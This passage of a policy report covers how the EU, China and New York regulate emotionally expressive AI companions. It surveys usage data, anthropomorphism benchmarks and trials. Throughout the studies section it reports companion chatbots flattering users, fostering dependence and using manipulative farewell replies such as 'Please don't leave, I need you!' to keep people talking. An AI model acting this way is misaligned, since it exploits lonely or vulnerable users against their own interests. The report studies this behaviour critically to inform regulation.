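Campaigners disagreed about the ban. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, strongly supported it for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, because existing law mainly covered distributing the images, not making them. Two months later AlgorithmWatch also signed EDRi's paper, which called the new prohibitions rushed and argued that they should have been added through the Act's annual review. The guidance is also late again. The consultation on draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect, according to the Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026).

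This ban was not preemptive, since the regulation itself cites the "widespread use" of these systems. But it shows that the EU can add a ban on a feature within a year when there is a scandal and a suitable bill is already going through the legislature.

The conditions for companies could also be useful in a law on emotional chatbots. Legislators could prohibit products intended to make users emotionally dependent, and require general-purpose chatbots to have reasonable safeguards against such dependence. The safeguard requirement would be much harder to enforce for chatbots than for image generators, because a regulator can test an image generator in an afternoon by asking it for forbidden pictures, while dependence takes time to develop.

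## What studies show about emotionally expressive chatbots

It is probably too late for the United States and Britain to ban affectionate chatbot text preemptively. Millions of people already turn to chatbots for comfort, and most use general-purpose products, not ones sold as companions. Video avatars, robots and toys that express emotion may still be rare enough for an early ban, but there is little data on how many people use them.

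### How many people use chatbots for company

Survey estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship vary widely because the surveys ask different questions. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10 percent of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4 percent, or roughly ten million people, for companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, put the share of "AI companion users" at 27 percent of adult internet users in May. But it counted anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes in the past six months, including entertainment. Only a fifth of this group had turned to AI when lonely. That is about 5 percent of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for companionship.

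Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks down the February results by age. The first two columns of figures below show those results, and the last column shows results from the Elon poll.

| Age | Emotional support or advice | Companionship | Any of seven personal uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 7% | 36% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 6% | 38% |
| 50–64 | 4% | 2% | 17% |
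| 65 and over | 2% | 1% | 14% |

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that 33 percent of 2,028 adults had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and that 4 percent did so daily. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that, among people in the same sample who had sought company or support from AI, 68 percent had used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and only 5 percent had used products designed for companionship. A ban that covered only advertised companions would therefore miss most of this use. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reported that 31 percent of regular British users of language models sought personal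 and emotional support from them in December 2025.

The figures for teenagers are harder to reconcile. In autumn 2025, Pew Research Center found that 12 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16 percent for casual conversation. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported a much higher figure from the Jed Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds of its 5,500 respondents, aged 9 to 17, used chatbots for schoolwork and also either as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

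That question is much broader than Pew's. The students also came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, according to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so Pew's figure is probably a better guide to the country. Among younger children, 36 percent of nine-year-olds and 73 percent of 13-year-olds had tried a chatbot, though not necessarily for company, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

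Fewer figures exist for more expressive products. In the Elon poll, 83 percent of companion users had used ChatGPT, 8 percent Character.AI, and 6 percent Alexa Plus, Amazon's voice assistant. ChatGPT can also speak, so these figures do not show how many people listen to an expressive voice. The poll's list of products included no robots or toys.

The feature is also more common than a count of people who look for company would suggest. Kirk and colleagues had an AI model score 100 chatbot models, released between 2023 and 2025, on how much they behaved as if they wanted a relationship with the user. The average rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. A user who only wants a recipe may therefore get much the same friendly manner as a lonely user.

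### How researchers measure humanlike behaviour

A regulator could pay people to read a chatbot's conversations and judge how emotional it is, but researchers increasingly use other AI models for this. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) presents one such test, AnthroBench, which looks for 14 humanlike behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states such as feelings, and attempts to build a relationship with the user.

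One AI model plays the user in 960 conversations, starting each with a prepared message and continuing for five exchanges. In one conversation, the simulated user complains of burnout and asks what the chatbot most enjoyed doing as a child. Three other models judge whether each behaviour appears in each reply, and a behaviour counts if at least two of them find it. The only exception is the use of words like "I", which a program counts.

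Ibrahim and colleagues tested four general-purpose models from 2024 and found that they behaved similarly. All four validated the user in more than half of their replies. Humanlike behaviour was most common when the simulated user wanted friendship. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, so a test of only one reply would miss many of them.

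Human raters agreed with the AI judges about as often as they agreed with one another. For most behaviours, the judges' precision, roughly the share of their labels that people confirmed, was over 85 percent. To test whether the behaviours affect real users, the researchers prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to act either very humanlike or barely humanlike, and 1,101 people each talked to one version for 10 to 20 minutes. On average, people rated the very humanlike version 4 out of 5 for humanlikeness and the other version 3.25.

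*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested how models respond to users who already seem attached. It used 368 messages based on Reddit posts in which people described their relationships with chatbots. A single AI judge rated each reply for traits that encourage companionship, such as flattery or coaxing the user to stay, and for traits that set boundaries, such as suggesting a friend or a therapist.

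All four models tested encouraged companionship more than they discouraged it. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Anthropic's Claude-4 Sonnet was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship. But Claude and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries when users disclosed loneliness or depression.

Emotional expression is also hard to classify. When a user thanked Gemma-3 for understanding them, it replied that as an AI it did not experience things as humans do, but that the message "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)". A judge could reasonably call this reply either a humanlike claim or a disclaimer.

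*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) repeated INTIMA's measurements with three AI judges, who each rated every trait low, medium or high. The judges gave three different ratings in only about 1.6 percent of cases. If they had picked ratings at random, this would have happened 22 percent of the time, so they were responding to something in the text. But the 1.6 percent doesn't count cases where two judges agreed and the third did not, and AI judges can agree with one another and still differ from people.

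*CompanionBench* (2026), a test in Chinese and English, tries to distinguish real support from the appearance of warmth. For example, a chatbot can seem warm while always agreeing with the user, but real support sometimes requires challenging them. The paper found that leading models mostly failed on support, not warmth. This distinction is more useful to a legislature than a count of emotional phrases, but it is harder to score, and a company would have more room to dispute the result.

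### What a test could prove to a regulator

A test can prove that a chatbot produced a forbidden sentence. Under a behaviour list such as New York's, one transcript might be enough to show a violation. Passing a test is much weaker evidence that a chatbot obeys the law, which is what a regulator would want to learn from a safety assessment like the one in China's 2026 rules.

An inspector could hold 960 conversations, as in AnthroBench, without the chatbot once declaring its love. By a standard statistical rule (three divided by 960), the inspector could then be 95 percent confident only that it does so in fewer than about 0.3 percent of conversations. On a service with a million conversations a day, that would still allow about 3,000 declarations daily. Even this estimate assumes that real users behave like the simulated one and stop after five exchanges.

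The results also depend on the instructions a model receives. Ibrahim and colleagues made the same Gemini model very humanlike or barely humanlike just by changing its prompt, so a test of the underlying model is weak evidence of how an app that adds its own instructions will behave. Users change a chatbot's behaviour too. In the Elon poll, 28 percent of companion users had told their chatbot how to treat them and 16 percent had customised its personality. A regulator would also have to repeat the test after each significant update.

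Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control. Kirk and colleagues altered one, Llama-3.1-70B, with a "steering vector", a set of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it writes. Adding the vector made the model seek a relationship with the user, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. A check with 297 people found little loss of coherence. Anyone with the skills and a powerful enough computer could do the same at home, but a regulator could still act against a company that offered such a model as a service.

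The experiment also suggests that a developer can make a model less expressive without making it incoherent, which would help regulators. But the developer probably can't remove the feature entirely. *CompanionSim* (2026), which analysed 1,920 simulated conversations, argues that any chatbot that talks with people in ordinary language will show some companionship behaviour. A ban would therefore have to name specific behaviours or limit how often they may appear. With a limit, the judges' mistakes would matter, and a company just over it could demand that people reread the conversations.

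A regulator could get better evidence by having companies run AI judges on real conversations instead of simulated ones. But 39 percent of the companion users in the Elon poll had told AI things they would not tell other people, so the search for violations would include some very private conversations.

### Expressiveness and attachment

Studies of people who already use companion chatbots can't easily separate the effects of warmth from the effects of heavy use, because warmth may keep people talking. To address this, Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot on a fixed schedule of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of five versions of Llama, from very cold to very warm, and a subject, either personal matters or British politics. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

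On 100-point scales, people with the warmer versions felt 10 points better understood than people with the colder ones, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They also became about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. They never found their chatbot more helpful. They found it 11 points more engaging at first, but the difference had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session.

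After a month, the chatbot's warmth had made no detectable difference to people's emotional health or to their loneliness and social connections. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This nearly rules out a meaningful average effect over four weeks, good or bad, but a few vulnerable users could still be seriously harmed, and some harm could take longer to appear.

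Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. About 23 percent came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependence. They estimated that one more person would develop this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also discussed personal matters.

Attachment peaked at half the maximum strength of the steering vector used to vary warmth, and people liked the most effusive version less. The typical model released in 2025 was at a little over a quarter of the maximum on the same scale. A ban on only the most extreme displays of emotion might therefore leave the level that produces the most attachment legal, and companies would have a commercial reason to aim for it.

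This trial is the best evidence that a chatbot's manner, and not just the time people spend with it, creates attachment. But "warmth" covered jokes, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user, so the trial does not isolate the effect of simulated emotion. It also compared warm models with deliberately cold ones, so making an ordinary chatbot neutral would probably have a smaller effect.

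### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) and its companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), describe a randomised trial run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Each participant used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and their tasks were personal, impersonal or open-ended. The researchers measured loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), emotional dependence (from 1 to 5), time spent with other people and problematic use of the chatbot.

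Heavier use in this trial was associated with greater loneliness and dependence, according to CompanionBench's summary. The researchers randomly assigned the voices and tasks but not the amount of use. Lonely people may have chosen to talk to the chatbot more, so this result is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between the voices would be.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. This could mean that chatbots take the place of friends, or that people who are losing friends for some other reason feel worse and spend more time with chatbots.

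The Jed Foundation's survey has the same problem. Students who used AI when in distress were more likely to report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts, but Kayla Anderson, who leads the charity's research, told NPR that the data could not show whether the AI use or the poor mental health came first. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said preliminary research suggested that each might affect the other.

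The evidence that warmth creates attachment is experimental, while the evidence that heavy use harms people is mostly correlational. Banning chatbots from expressing emotion would reduce heavy use only if their emotional expression keeps people talking. Kirk and colleagues could not test this because they fixed the length of the sessions.

### What companions do when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied one way chatbots keep people talking. They had an AI model pose as a user 200 times on each of six companion apps. Each time, the model said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the companion's reply. Two people then classified the replies and agreed almost every time.

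On five of the apps, an average of 37 percent of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai. None of the replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used emotional manipulation.

To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. People who got the polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed for 42 seconds. The most effective reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people for 98 seconds.

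Curiosity explained why the "one more thing" reply kept people talking. Anger also led people to answer manipulative replies, but enjoyment explained none of the effect. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

The teaser, the most effective reply, expresses no emotion. A ban on claims of humanlike feeling would therefore cover "I need you" but not the teaser, which kept people talking more than twice as long. A ban on discouraging users from leaving would cover both. The experiment does not show that either reply causes dependence, since it measured only a minute or so of extra conversation on one occasion. In a later experiment, manipulative replies also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, which gives companies some reason to avoid such replies even without a law.

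### Comfort and dependence

Earlier research by De Freitas and colleagues found that companion chatbots can also make people less lonely, mainly because users feel heard. In one of their studies, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Kirk and colleagues found that warm models improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than cold ones did, but the benefit shrank over the month. Both results can be true, since a chatbot can comfort someone for an evening without making them less lonely a month later.

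For some users, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24 and found that 12 percent had used generative AI for their mental health. Of these, 69 percent used tools not designed for that purpose, and 65 percent said they had no one they trusted to confide in. In the Elon poll, 51 percent of companion users said talking to AI helped when they were stressed or upset, and only 6 percent said it sometimes discouraged them from talking to other people. These are self-reports, and users who have become dependent may misjudge the effects.

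When a user in the INTIMA test mentioned anxiety and depression, Claude-4 replied that the feelings were "valid and important", while Phi-4 suggested seeing a mental health professional. Kaffee and colleagues preferred replies that set boundaries, but a good counsellor might begin with Claude's words and make the referral later. A cold chatbot can also hurt users. In the British trial, 15.8 percent of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions.

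An exemption for therapy would also be difficult to write. Kirk and colleagues tested general-purpose AI, so their finding of no benefit may not apply to chatbots trained to provide treatment. But a trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced depression would not show that its expressions of emotion had helped, because the exercises or advice might have caused the improvement. To find out, researchers would have to compare warm and neutral versions of the same treatment. Until they do, the case for banning pleas not to leave is stronger than the case for banning warmth in general. Such pleas keep people in conversations they are trying to end, and Flourish offers support without them.

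## China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI companions

China regulates companion chatbots as a separate kind of product. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the national internet regulator) and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services. Since 15 July, the measures have barred companies from offering minors a virtual partner or relative. Companies may still offer both to adults, but they must not make users of any age emotionally dependent.

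These rules came too late to preempt text-based companions. Caixin Global's *China Proposes Limits on AI Companion Apps to Curb Addiction* (2025) reported that AI social apps in China had 70.3 million active users in November 2025, or about one person in twenty. A state research centre surveyed more than 8,500 minors that year, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Over 60 percent had used AI, and over 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people.

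The rules may have come before humanlike companion robots were widely deployed. *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), a report by *Southern Metropolis Daily*'s video service, 南都N视频, describes a lifelike humanoid robot that the company UBTech launched on 30 June as an emotional companion. The robot cost at least 119,800 yuan (about $18,000), and UBTech expected to deliver the first ones in mid-September, two months after the Measures took effect. The company said that it treated the Measures as a minimum standard, and that the robots were for adults and were not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners. This position is stricter than the law requires.

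### What counts as a companion service

Article 2 defines a category of services that use AI to simulate a person's personality traits, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public "sustained emotional interaction" through text, images, audio or video.

The Measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only if these services do not involve sustained emotional interaction, according to シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text. A company therefore cannot avoid the rules just by labelling an AI companion a work assistant.

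The draft that the regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), published for comment on 27 December 2025 differed in several ways.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Measures of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction with an AI that simulates a human personality | The same, but only if the interaction is sustained |
| Exclusions | None listed | Customer service, question answering, work, education and research tools without sustained emotional interaction |
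| Minors | Emotional companions allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives, and consent required for other companions if the user is under 14 |
| Elderly users | No simulating a user's relatives or other people close to them | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Threats of suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The company must offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
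| Training models on users' chats | Only with separate consent | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, published in February, Singer and Sheehan (2026) pointed out that the draft's definition could cover nearly every public chatbot, since most of them sound human and will discuss feelings if asked. They doubted that the regulator would accept the cost to China's AI industry and expected it to soften the clause on training data. The final text softened that clause and narrowed the definition with the word "sustained" and a list of exclusions.

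The rule for minors became stricter, however. The draft would have let a 16-year-old have a virtual boyfriend if a parent agreed, but the Measures prohibit this even with a parent's permission. The Measures also dropped a provision that would have let parents have a child's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* had objected that a parent could use this provision to erase years of a teenager's conversations with a single email.

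The regulator dropped the bar on simulating elderly users' relatives, probably because the government wants companies to build companions for old people. Article 6 of the Measures encourages this, along with childcare and support for people with special needs. China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, and more than half of them live without their children. Simulated relatives are clearly dual-use, because a widow may want to hear her husband's voice again, but a simulated son could persuade her to send money to a stranger. Article 8 still prohibits manipulating users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. The regulator therefore replaced a ban on the product with a ban on one way of abusing it, which permits the widow's use but requires someone to detect the abuse.

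### The ban for minors and the rules for all ages

Article 14 prohibits services that offer minors "virtual intimate relationships", such as virtual relatives and virtual partners. The ban is based on the role the AI plays, so a virtual girlfriend for a 17-year-old is illegal even if it never says anything affectionate. The article doesn't list virtual best friends, and it is unclear whether friendship counts as an intimate relationship. If it does not, a 15-year-old may have a virtual best friend without a parent's permission, and the AI may say "I missed you today". New York's law instead lists forbidden behaviours.

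China's ban thus covers a kind of relationship, not emotional expression. This makes it easier to apply, because a company can delete every character labelled "boyfriend" without examining what the characters say, but also easier to evade by changing the label.

The rules for all ages more directly address the harm that worries the regulator, but they are also vaguer. Article 8 prohibits catering to users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. This is mostly an effect threshold, but it doesn't specify how much dependence is too much. Article 10 adds a purpose test, which bars companies from aiming to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Few companies would write down such a goal, but a company that rewards its engineers for longer conversations may still have one in practice. Internal performance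 targets would therefore probably be better evidence than a mission statement.

Other duties are easier to check. The service must tell users that they are talking to AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them how long they have been online. If it detects signs of dependence, it must display a prominent notice that the replies come from a machine. It must give users in extreme distress a comforting reply that encourages them to seek help.

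Article 19 may impose the most useful of these duties. When a user asks to leave, by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. This seems to cover both the plea "I need you" and the teaser "one more thing" from the American experiment on farewells, though that depends on whether an ordinary "goodnight" counts as a keyword. A regulator could test compliance in a few minutes.

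### How the checks work

Suppose a start-up wants to release a companion app. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out what it would have to do, article by article:

1. Before launch, the start-up assesses the safety of its own service and sends a report to the internet regulator's office in its province. It must do this again if it adds companion functions or if new technology changes the service significantly.
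2. The app store checks that the company has completed its assessment and official filings. If not, the store can refuse to list the app, and it can later suspend or remove one that breaks the rules.
3. The company must also submit an assessment when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
4. The provincial office reviews the reports on paper every year. If a company has skipped an assessment, the office can order one and inspect the premises.
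5. If officials find a significant risk, or if something has already gone wrong, they can summon the company's head and demand changes.
6. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has suffered.

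The maximum fine is about $30,000, compared with €35 million or more under the European Union's AI Act. A $30,000 fine would hardly affect a large company. Closure orders and removal from app stores are much more serious, and removal could ruin a small company within weeks.

This is far more checking than any of the weapons treaties provided, and it starts earlier than most consumer regulation. But the company does the first assessment itself, and the Measures do not require an official to approve it before launch. The app store is the only outside party that must look at the paperwork before users can download the app. Its staff can confirm that a report exists, but they are unlikely to know whether the companion makes people dependent.

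They might not learn this from the report either. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* notes that assessments do not have to cover emotional dependence, which is a strange omission in rules intended to prevent it. Dependence would show up only indirectly, for example in figures on how long people use the service. Those figures could still be useful, because companies must report users' hours and ages, and a provincial office could see whether heavy use among teenagers was falling from one report to the next.

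App stores also can't check a companion that runs on a website. The Measures do not mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins thinks the rules are unlikely to cover them. China's internet controls block many foreign services anyway, but most other governments do not have such controls and may not want them.

### Why three large companies removed their personas

Before the Measures took effect on 15 July, the general-purpose chatbots Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao offered personas, which are characters with a set personality that users can return to. On Doubao, users could create their own and give them a cloned voice. Tencent removed personas from Yuanbao on 30 June. In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would remove personas from Doubao and Qwen on 15 July. Doubao had about 345 million monthly active users in March and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security,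 though only some of these users would have used personas.

程 (2026) found in the *Beijing News* article *告别“赛博恋人”？* that both apps still let people open recommended personas on the afternoon of 15 July, although Doubao no longer let them create new ones. By the evening, Doubao had removed the whole section.

ByteDance stayed in the companion business, directing Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate role-playing app. It gave them until 15 October to save their old conversations.

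The Measures did not require the companies to remove personas for adults. A content safety specialist quoted in 南都N视频's *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务* (2026) said the companies had closed the feature because they had not finished their new safety assessments. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, told 南都N视频 that it was safer to close the feature altogether. She said users had made too many personas to check them all, and one built as a tool might gradually become a companion as it remembered more about its user.

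These explanations are compatible, and they also account for Maoxiang. A company that keeps its companions in a separate app can build age checks and usage limits for that app alone, without imposing them on hundreds of millions of people who want help with tasks such as spreadsheets. *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), an article in China's official science and technology newspaper, 科技日报, quotes the academic Sang Jitao, who attributed the removals to the personas' long-term memory and fixed characters. Those features make a relationship feel continuous, so the word "sustained" in Article 2 gives companies a reason to remove personas that have them.

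Adults lost companions that were still legal. In *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026), *China News Weekly* (中国新闻周刊) interviewed a woman whose boyfriend had died in a car accident in late June. She had used Doubao to copy his voice and entered his personality and their shared memories. Four days after she finished, she learned that the service was closing, and said it felt like losing him again. Another user had noticed in April that her "gentle older sister" companion had become colder and would no longer hug her. Some parents, though, were relieved.

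Such losses result from acting after people have become attached, and they are a reason to give users more notice than the Measures require. Article 20 requires a company to tell users, if it can, before it closes a companion service, but sets no minimum notice period. Doubao's users had less than two weeks' notice before the personas stopped replying.

### Age checks

Article 14 depends on age assurance, meaning any method of checking whether a user is a minor. The Measures require "effective" methods but do not name one. Age assurance should be easier in China than in most countries because China has a national identity system and already uses it to restrict minors' gaming.

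钟 (2026), in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, an article in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, found in August that apps including EVE and MoMood asked users whether they were 18. Anyone who said yes had to provide a name, an identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Some apps also locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

Maoxiang, the app to which ByteDance directed Doubao's users, seemed to be less strict. According to Just Security, its privacy policy of 15 July said only that the platform "may" require age verification. The mode for minors came on only if users said they were underage, or if they or a guardian switched it on. It left only four characters: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a tutor in classical Chinese and a homework helper. Minors who wanted a virtual girlfriend therefore had a reason not to disclose their age.

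Identity checks can also fail, because a teenager can register with a parent's identity number or phone. Scanning the user's face at each login would make this harder, but it would add biometric data to a service that already stores intimate conversations. The Measures call for companies to protect privacy while identifying minors, but don't specify how.

### Enforcement since July

Officials began acting against companion apps before the Measures existed. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the company behind Zhumengdao over vulgar content that harmed minors. In spring 2026 reporters from *Southern Metropolis Daily* tested several apps and found that users could skip the youth mode with one tap. Hangzhou's regulator then had one of them, EchoMe, removed from app stores, and it had not returned by 21 July. Shanghai's regulator had also removed 14,000 AI personas in a special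 campaign, according to a commentator quoted in the newspaper's July report.

Not every app complied when the Measures took effect. Reporters returned to another app, Miaowu Xiaoshouji, from 15 July and found that it had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including a 16-year-old girl.

*AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026) reports that on 20 July the national regulator publicised a four-month campaign to protect minors online. The first stage targeted, among other things, AI software that created unsuitable characters or produced suggestive content. In the second stage, officials were to check how apps let users enter and leave the mode for minors, and look for unsuitable apps in the children's sections of app stores.

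All these cases concern sexual or vulgar content, or weak protection for minors. Chinese regulators have policed such material online for years and can recognise it in a screenshot. No company is known to have been punished because an adult became dependent on an otherwise decent companion. The ban on inducing dependence, the most original part of the Measures, is so far the least tested.

### Whether the rules have worked

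Supporters of the rules can point out that three of China's largest technology companies quickly removed a popular feature, meeting the deadline without a court case or a fine. Laws that rely on lawsuits, like those in several American states, may take years to produce a similar change.

However, Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* reported that several other chatbot apps received an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began to require identity checks. These users may be better protected than they were on a general-purpose chatbot, provided the new apps follow the rules. But if the apps behave like Miaowu Xiaoshouji, users will have moved from the most cautious companies to the least cautious. The user thresholds may help a little, since an app that grows past 100,000 monthly users has to submit a new assessment.

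Visible compliance is also weak evidence that people are less dependent on their companions. Yao Rong, a professor at East China Normal University, told 钟 that pop-ups and a mode for minors do not prove that a platform has done its duty. Regulators also need to check whether the design encourages people to keep talking, and whether the company acts effectively when it finds a problem. A reminder every two hours is easy to install and to dismiss. Making the companion less flattering would probably do more to reduce dependence, but the company could lose customers.

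The hardest case is a general-purpose chatbot that becomes a confidant. A student might use Doubao for homework and, after a few weeks, start telling it every night about her parents' divorce. It has no persona, but it answers kindly and remembers what she said the night before. If regulators classify the product by what it mainly offers, it is a study assistant and the Measures do not apply. If they look at the conversations instead, the exclusion for education no longer applies because the emotional interaction is sustained. ByteDance could identify such users only by monitoring their conversations.

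Removing personas does little for this student. She may be fairly typical if China resembles Britain, where most people who sought company or support from AI used general-purpose products. The Measures have made companies separate the products that are plainly companions from the rest, which is a real achievement for rules based on a service category, but they have not separated the two kinds of conversation.

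### Chinese criticism of the definitions

董 and 汪 (2026), two scholars at Xiamen University, consider the term "emotional interaction" too abstract to enforce precisely in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They worry that it could bring low-risk services such as customer support under strict rules. This criticism fits the December draft better than the final text, which lists exclusions, but they are right that the Measures do not specify when an interaction becomes emotional.

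They suggest looking at four factors: whether the interaction continues over time, whether the AI adapts to a particular user, whether its emotional responses go beyond the task, and whether the service exists mainly to create a relationship. A service need not meet all four, and the homework chatbot would meet the first three. But they also propose rewriting Article 2 to cover services whose "main function or feature" is an emotional relationship, which would probably leave the homework chatbot out. This wording gives companies more certainty by ignoring part of the problem that the four factors describe well.

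Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, proposed a more technical test while the draft was open for comment. According to Singer and Sheehan, an interaction would count as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the AI is actively recognising emotions, the results affect its replies, and it uses a structured empathetic style. A complaints bot that detects anger and apologises would meet the first two. A companion that declares its love to everyone, without trying to read their moods, would meet at most one. The test suits engineers because they can check whether a component is switched on, but it seems to misclassify both products.

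The Xiamen scholars also object that the Measures base special protection only on age, covering minors and elderly people. A 30-year-old with severe depression gets only the general protections. They want companies to assess users' vulnerability before offering highly immersive functions, by questionnaire if necessary. They accept that this would involve sensitive information and say that companies must not use it for advertising or pricing. Even with that restriction, a depressed person might reasonably prefer not to tell an app company about their condition.

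The scholars also object that the final text does not define "provider". If a start-up builds a virtual boyfriend on a model rented from a larger company, the Measures do not make clear which duties fall on the larger company. The scholars would hold the larger company responsible for the companion only if it knew or should have known how the start-up was using the model, and failed to take reasonable precautions. This division is sensible because the start-up writes the character's instructions and decides how the character says goodbye.

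Technical standards could settle some of these questions. The standards committee had asked for proposals by February, but when the Measures took effect in July, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said that supporting standards and more detailed supervision were still to come (郭, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*). Zhang Linghan was referring to the same gap when she called the unclear "critical point" for intervention the hardest part of the new rules. A company may break the law if it intervenes too late, but intervening too early may interrupt a user who was only having a bad day.

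## New York's 2026 ban on companion features for minors

On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which forbids companies from offering 12 "unsafe AI companion features" to under-18s. Unlike China's ban on certain kinds of companion for minors, the law bans certain things a chatbot might say to them. One of the 12 features is any output suggesting that the chatbot experiences human emotions, so S9051B is the closest existing law to a ban on humanlike emotional expression.

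Teenagers were already using AI companions when New York passed its 2026 ban, so the ban is not preemptive. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 72 percent of 1,060 American teenagers had tried an AI companion (Popular AI, 2026, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*). Pew found that a much smaller share used AI for casual conversation, but that share still represents a lot of teenagers. New York had also regulated companions before. A law in force since November 2025 requires companies to adopt safeguards and remind users that they are talking to AI (Manatt, *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*).

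The new law prohibits features instead of requiring notices, but only for minors. Adults can still use an affectionate chatbot after proving their age. For some products, the law may precede wide use. It covers spoken as well as written chatbots, so it would probably prohibit a robot from telling a child that it is lonely, and few children own such a robot yet.

### The twelve features

The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), applies to a feature that produces a listed behaviour "at any point" in a conversation. Ten of the 12 features fall into six groups. The examples are invented.

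| Group | What the chatbot may not do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity and feelings | Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions; deceive minors about being a machine without sentience | "I was lonely while you were at school." |
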